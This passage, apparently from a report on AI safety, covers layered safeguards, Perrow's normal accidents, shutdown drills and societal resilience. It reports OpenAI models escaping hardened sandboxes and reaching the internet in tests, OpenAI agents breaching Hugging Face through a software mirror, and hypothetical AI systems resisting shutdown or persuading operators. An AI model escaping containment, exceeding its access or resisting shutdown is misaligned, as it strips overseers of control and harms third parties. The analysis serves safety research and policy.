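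OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists among the models' findings escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses in a test than for another company to find them in its servers. But the findings also show that the stronger isolation had holes, and a test by OpenAI's own models may miss weaknesses that those models are bad at finding.

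OpenAI wants a written safety argument before a major training run continues. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behavior. For layered safeguards, a useful argument would include how often the layers fail together, since this can't be worked out from the figures for single layers.

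### Whether more layers cause more accidents

Adding safeguards can also make a system more dangerous. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument for this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

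Every safeguard adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. Three layers can interact in three pairs, and six layers in 15. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Extra layers can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that staff may check less carefully when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and that managers may use the added safety to justify taking more risk.

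The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's idea to the Hugging Face breach. The claim of interactive complexity is well supported, since OpenAI had set up Artifactory partly to keep sandboxes from contacting public software sites directly, and it became the way out. Tight coupling is harder to see, because more than six weeks passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the breach, which was plenty of time to intervene.

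Perrow thought society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation essay replies that people may reasonably accept some accidents and learn from them, as they did in 1988, when the Morris worm disabled about 6,000 computers and led to the first computer emergency response team. This is a fair reply for accidents people can repair, but it does not answer Perrow where a single failure would be too large to recover from.

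A developer who goes ahead can respond to Perrow by making each layer simpler. A training cluster with no internet connection has fewer ways to fail than one with a filter and a list of exceptions, but researchers can't use live websites.

It also helps to keep the layers separate, with different mechanisms, credentials and staff. Taking over a sandbox should not let an agent switch off the monitor. Control Room is only partly separate, since it is independent of researchers' code but connects to all their jobs. A fault in it could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once. That would be expensive, but the company could restart the work.

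Regular drills can find interactions that designers missed. Staff can disable one layer in a closed test environment and see whether the next one catches the problem, or order a halt without warning and time it. A drill before September 20 might have revealed that the automatic stop did not work. Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

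Such checks are harder for a model already in public use. Companies spread large models across many data centers so that no single breakdown will interrupt the service, but this also makes the models harder to shut down. Shutdown drills should cover every site where the model runs, including those that another company operates. They should also include restarting the model, because staff will be slower to order a shutdown if they expect to lose days of work.

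## Preparing society for failures and attacks that involve AI

Shutdown drills protect a developer's systems, but a failure can also harm people who have no say in how the developer runs those systems. Hospitals, banks and power companies need their own defenses. Schneier made the general case for such defenses more than a decade before AI agents came into wide use.

### Why prevention runs out

In *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, Schneier (2013) argued that technology gives more power to both attackers and defenders, but that attackers usually benefit first because they have no bureaucracy to slow them down and destroying something is easier than protecting it. Most security works after the fact. For example, people may own baseball bats, but the police arrest anyone who uses one in a riot. This approach is acceptable only while society can tolerate the damage one person does before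 being arrested. As the possible damage grows, governments turn to surveillance and bans, which Schneier thought work better against amateurs than against professionals.

He also argued that as destruction gets easier and the group gets larger, it becomes almost certain that someone will destroy the group. As a hypothetical example, suppose each person able to cause a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent. With 10,000 it is about 10 percent, and with a million it is more than 99.99 percent.

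Resilience reduces the damage without changing those odds. Schneier pointed out that the United States had survived Hurricane Katrina's destruction of New Orleans, and said it should plan on surviving such losses again. But he found it hard to see how resilience could do more than provide extra time, because technology would keep advancing and nobody knew how to adapt defenses fast enough.

### Systems that owners can and cannot patch

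In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without expert help. Anthropic gave only a limited number of companies access. That year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

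In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan consider what defenders should do about this. They sort systems by how easily someone can verify that a flaw is real and then patch it.

| Kind of system | Examples | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify and patch | Phones, web browsers, major internet services | Constant testing by defensive AI agents, and fast patches |
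| Hard or impossible to patch | Thermostats, fridges, industrial equipment | A restrictive firewall with constant updates |
| Hard to verify | Cloud platforms with thousands of interacting services | Traceable activity, and only the access each component needs |

Raghavan and Schneier expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. One reader objected that a tool that finds only some flaws favors the attacker. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defenders fix 90. If an attacker's tool has a 10 percent chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one.

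This assumes that the two sides' tools find different flaws. If both sides use the same model, defenders who go first will already have fixed most of what the attacker finds. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens layered filters but helps defenders here. But defenders need access to a model as good as the attacker's before the attacker has it.

### Whether controls on AI models are futile

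By August 2026, Schneier had given up on restricting models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he wrote in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that all attempts at control were "futile", including limiting models to selected users, export controls, blocking certain questions, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. He argued that most of these measures apply in only one country, and that most do not affect models that people run on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free and open model that rivals American ones. A Czech company, Aisle, had reproduced Mythos's results with a smaller model and a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work.

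Controls can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic kept it from using their best models, so it used one from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. Schneier wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cybersecurity skills, so that defenders can use the best ones.

Calling a ban "futile" is too strong, even by Schneier's own account. In June, he had written in *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* that a ban could only delay the problem, but that the delay "might be useful" if people used it to decide what to do. He thought other leading models were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind. He doubted that anyone would use the time well, because no institution can coordinate a global response.

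However, a software company can patch its own products without a world government. Schneier reports that organizations with early access to Mythos used it to find and fix many flaws in their software. A few months is long enough to do this, but not to replace a country's electrical transformers.

Safeguards that stop only amateurs are also useful. In the invented example above, cutting the number of capable people from a million to 10,000 lowers the yearly chance of disaster from near certainty to about 10 percent. A kill switch can also help without working worldwide. A working one at OpenAI in July, with staff willing to use it, could have kept the company's agents out of Hugging Face. Schneier's argument is much stronger against a policy that relies on keeping a capability scarce for years.

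### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues reason much as Schneier does. They expect some technical safeguards to fail and treat societal resilience as a further layer of defense in depth. They divide the work of building resilience into four tasks.

Resisting a shock means making it less likely or less severe, for example by searching software for flaws before attackers find them. In one reported case from 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in software that people were using. We can't tell from a single case how often this would work, and similar tools also help attackers.

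Absorbing a shock means keeping essential services going while it lasts. A hospital can divide its network into segments to isolate infected computers while backup systems support the wards. This is established practice in cybersecurity, but there is little evidence of how well it works against attacks that use AI. One sector's preparations can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

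To recover without paying a ransom, an organization can rebuild its systems from offline backups. This too is a familiar measure that has had little testing against AI-assisted attacks. In the PocketOS case, the owner waited more than a day just to learn whether a copy had survived.

Adapting means changing a system so that the next shock does less harm, which requires knowing what went wrong last time. By signing the European Union's Code of Practice, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers have agreed to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the effect.

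They conclude that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is not. Their examples of useful measures come from emergencies that did not involve AI. Spending is also small. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

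### Measuring readiness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how ready a country is for failures and attacks that involve AI. Vulnerability, the first part of the assessment, means conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what the country can draw on right after a shock, including emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers slower work, such as training security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

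The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity of government agencies. But they could not say whether Australia was ready enough, because they had no standard for adequate resilience to AI risks. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only how countries compare.

Some of the proposed indicators are also rough. For example, the researchers would estimate a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people there who use GitHub, a site for sharing code. They left out loss of control over AI because they thought it was not yet defined well enough to measure.

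Counting resources cannot show whether they work together. A hospital might have generators, backups and a written plan, and still fail a drill. Timing how long its staff take to restore patient records from an offline copy would more directly answer Schneier's question of who on the spot can respond, but doing this across a whole country would be expensive.

### Planning for ordinary AI accidents

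In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) starts from Perrow's theory of normal accidents. He assumes that AI systems will keep causing damage, mostly well below catastrophe, and looks for ways to stop the damage from spreading, as firebreaks do in a forest fire.

- People who let an agent manage their money should keep a separate account that it cannot reach, so they can still pay their bills if it empties or locks the first one.
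- Companies should limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, including agents that belong to other firms. They should also cover AI incidents in their plans for staying in business during a disruption.
- Infrastructure operators should keep a way of running without AI, even if it is less efficient. A data center's operator should be able to stop one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down the whole site.

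Jackson also argues that resilience can give a country a competitive advantage. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5 percent lower accident costs eventually overtakes the leader.

How long that takes depends on how much is lost to accidents. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year. If the leader loses 98 units a year to accidents, it keeps 2, while the latecomer loses 93.1 and keeps 6.9. A five-year head start is then worth 10 units, which the latecomer makes up in about two years. If the leader loses only 20 units a year, it keeps 80 and the latecomer keeps 81, so catching up takes 400 years. A government that expects few accidents will therefore need some other reason to prepare.

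### Why brittleness persists

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike issued a faulty software update (Desouza, Watson and Xie, 2024, *CrowdStrike and digital ecosystem transitivity*). The update affected more than 8.5 million Windows computers (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024, *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*). Airlines canceled nearly 7,000 flights, and the outage disrupted hospitals, banks and 911 emergency lines. Just Security, a law and policy site, gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies. There was no attacker, but the damage spread as it does in a class break, because so many computers received the same defect.

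Raghavan and Schneier blame market incentives. A company that supplies such software does best in the short term by building its product deep into its customers' systems and spending little on redundancy or careful checking.

An invented example shows why a sensible manager might decide against a backup system. The system costs $1 million a year and would prevent an outage that happens once in 20 years. The outage would cost the company $10 million and its customers $90 million. The company's own expected loss is $0.5 million a year, so the backup looks like a waste of money. With the customers' losses included, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and the backup is well worth buying.

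The Foundation for American Innovation disagreed that government needed to step in, arguing that the market was already correcting itself. CrowdStrike's stock price fell by a quarter, and Delta Airlines hired a prominent lawyer to recover $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The foundation also warned that having more vendors could make glitches more frequent. That may be true, but frequent small outages could still do less harm than one that stops millions of computers. Lawsuits should make suppliers more careful, but they do not give customers a spare system.

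Customers have reasons to put off spending on protection. Jackson notes that a firm may hesitate to protect itself if failures can still reach it through less careful firms.

Schneier returned to the subject in a November 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, after a week of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and several banks. As far as he knew, the failures were unrelated, and neither cyberattacks nor AI had caused them. He argues that investors treat even competition as an inefficiency, since it means several companies do the same job. He thinks the solution is regulation and the hard part is finding the political will. In their 2024 essay, Raghavan and Schneier also advise engineers to keep deliberately breaking their systems and fixing what fails.

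Businesses that depend on one AI model have a similar weakness. Anthropic released Claude Fable on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off access for everyone. Fable was back in use by early August.

Customers had only had three days to start relying on Fable, which probably limited the harm. The same order a year later could have halted many businesses at once. A business would have been safer with an open model on its own computers, or with staff who could still do the work by hand, though both cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Extra data centers would not have helped, because the problem was legal, and a second American supplier might not have helped either, if the government had restricted its model too.

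### Surviving an emergency shutdown

Sometimes people may have to turn off infrastructure on purpose. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do about AI systems outside anyone's control. For accidents in which no system is resisting, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the system.

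An AI system that actively resists is harder to contain. The authorities might have to shut down data centers, then networks and, in the worst case, the power supply. Gruetzemacher warns that this last step would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Society therefore has to be able to survive these shutdowns. He would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work. His other priorities are medicines and power.

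He argues that such preparations would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. A simple rule is to shut down when the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the harm of the shutdown. If the shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the takeover, leaders should act when the probability is above 10 percent. If stocks of food and medicine reduce the shutdown's harm to a fiftieth of the takeover's, the threshold falls to 2 percent. But a lower threshold would lead to more shutdowns over false alarms, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover how to detect or verify a loss of control.

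Restoring the networks is also dangerous, because the AI system could start running again if operators have not yet removed it. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that no single country could manage a major incident of this kind without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty.

### Failures that allow no recovery

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for building resilience over restricting access to models. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rely more on defenses such as email filters. They also think restricting AI to a few companies would make society more brittle, because many people would depend on the same few systems. The Fable shutdown supports this last point.

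The newsletter post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recommends changes outside AI models to make society more resilient, in addition to safeguards within the models. It compares AI to cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seatbelts, crumple zones and speed limits.

Cars could get safer because people survived to learn from the crashes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would not give humanity that chance. They expect methods that worked on weaker systems to fail on the first one capable of overpowering humanity, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. They therefore want an international halt to development. If they are right, food stocks and offline backups would make no difference once such a system existed.

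Gruetzemacher accepts that regaining control would be impossible in some scenarios, but he thinks engineers can make those scenarios rarer. For example, power plants could keep a physical shutoff that no cyberattack can bypass. An AI system might still persuade the people in charge not to use it, though he considers persuasion a much less certain form of attack. His argument depends on engineers finding every route of attack in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt anyone can do that against something smarter than people.

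In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues now list societal resilience alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention is not enough. Combining prevention with resilience is easier to justify than relying on either alone, because controls cannot prevent every password theft or faulty update, and resilience does not help with a failure that nobody survives.

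How to divide the effort depends largely on whether serious AI failures will start small. The Hugging Face breach was small enough for OpenAI to study it and improve its monitoring and isolation. But people could still stop the models in that case, so the same improvements might not work on a system that could prevent people from stopping it.
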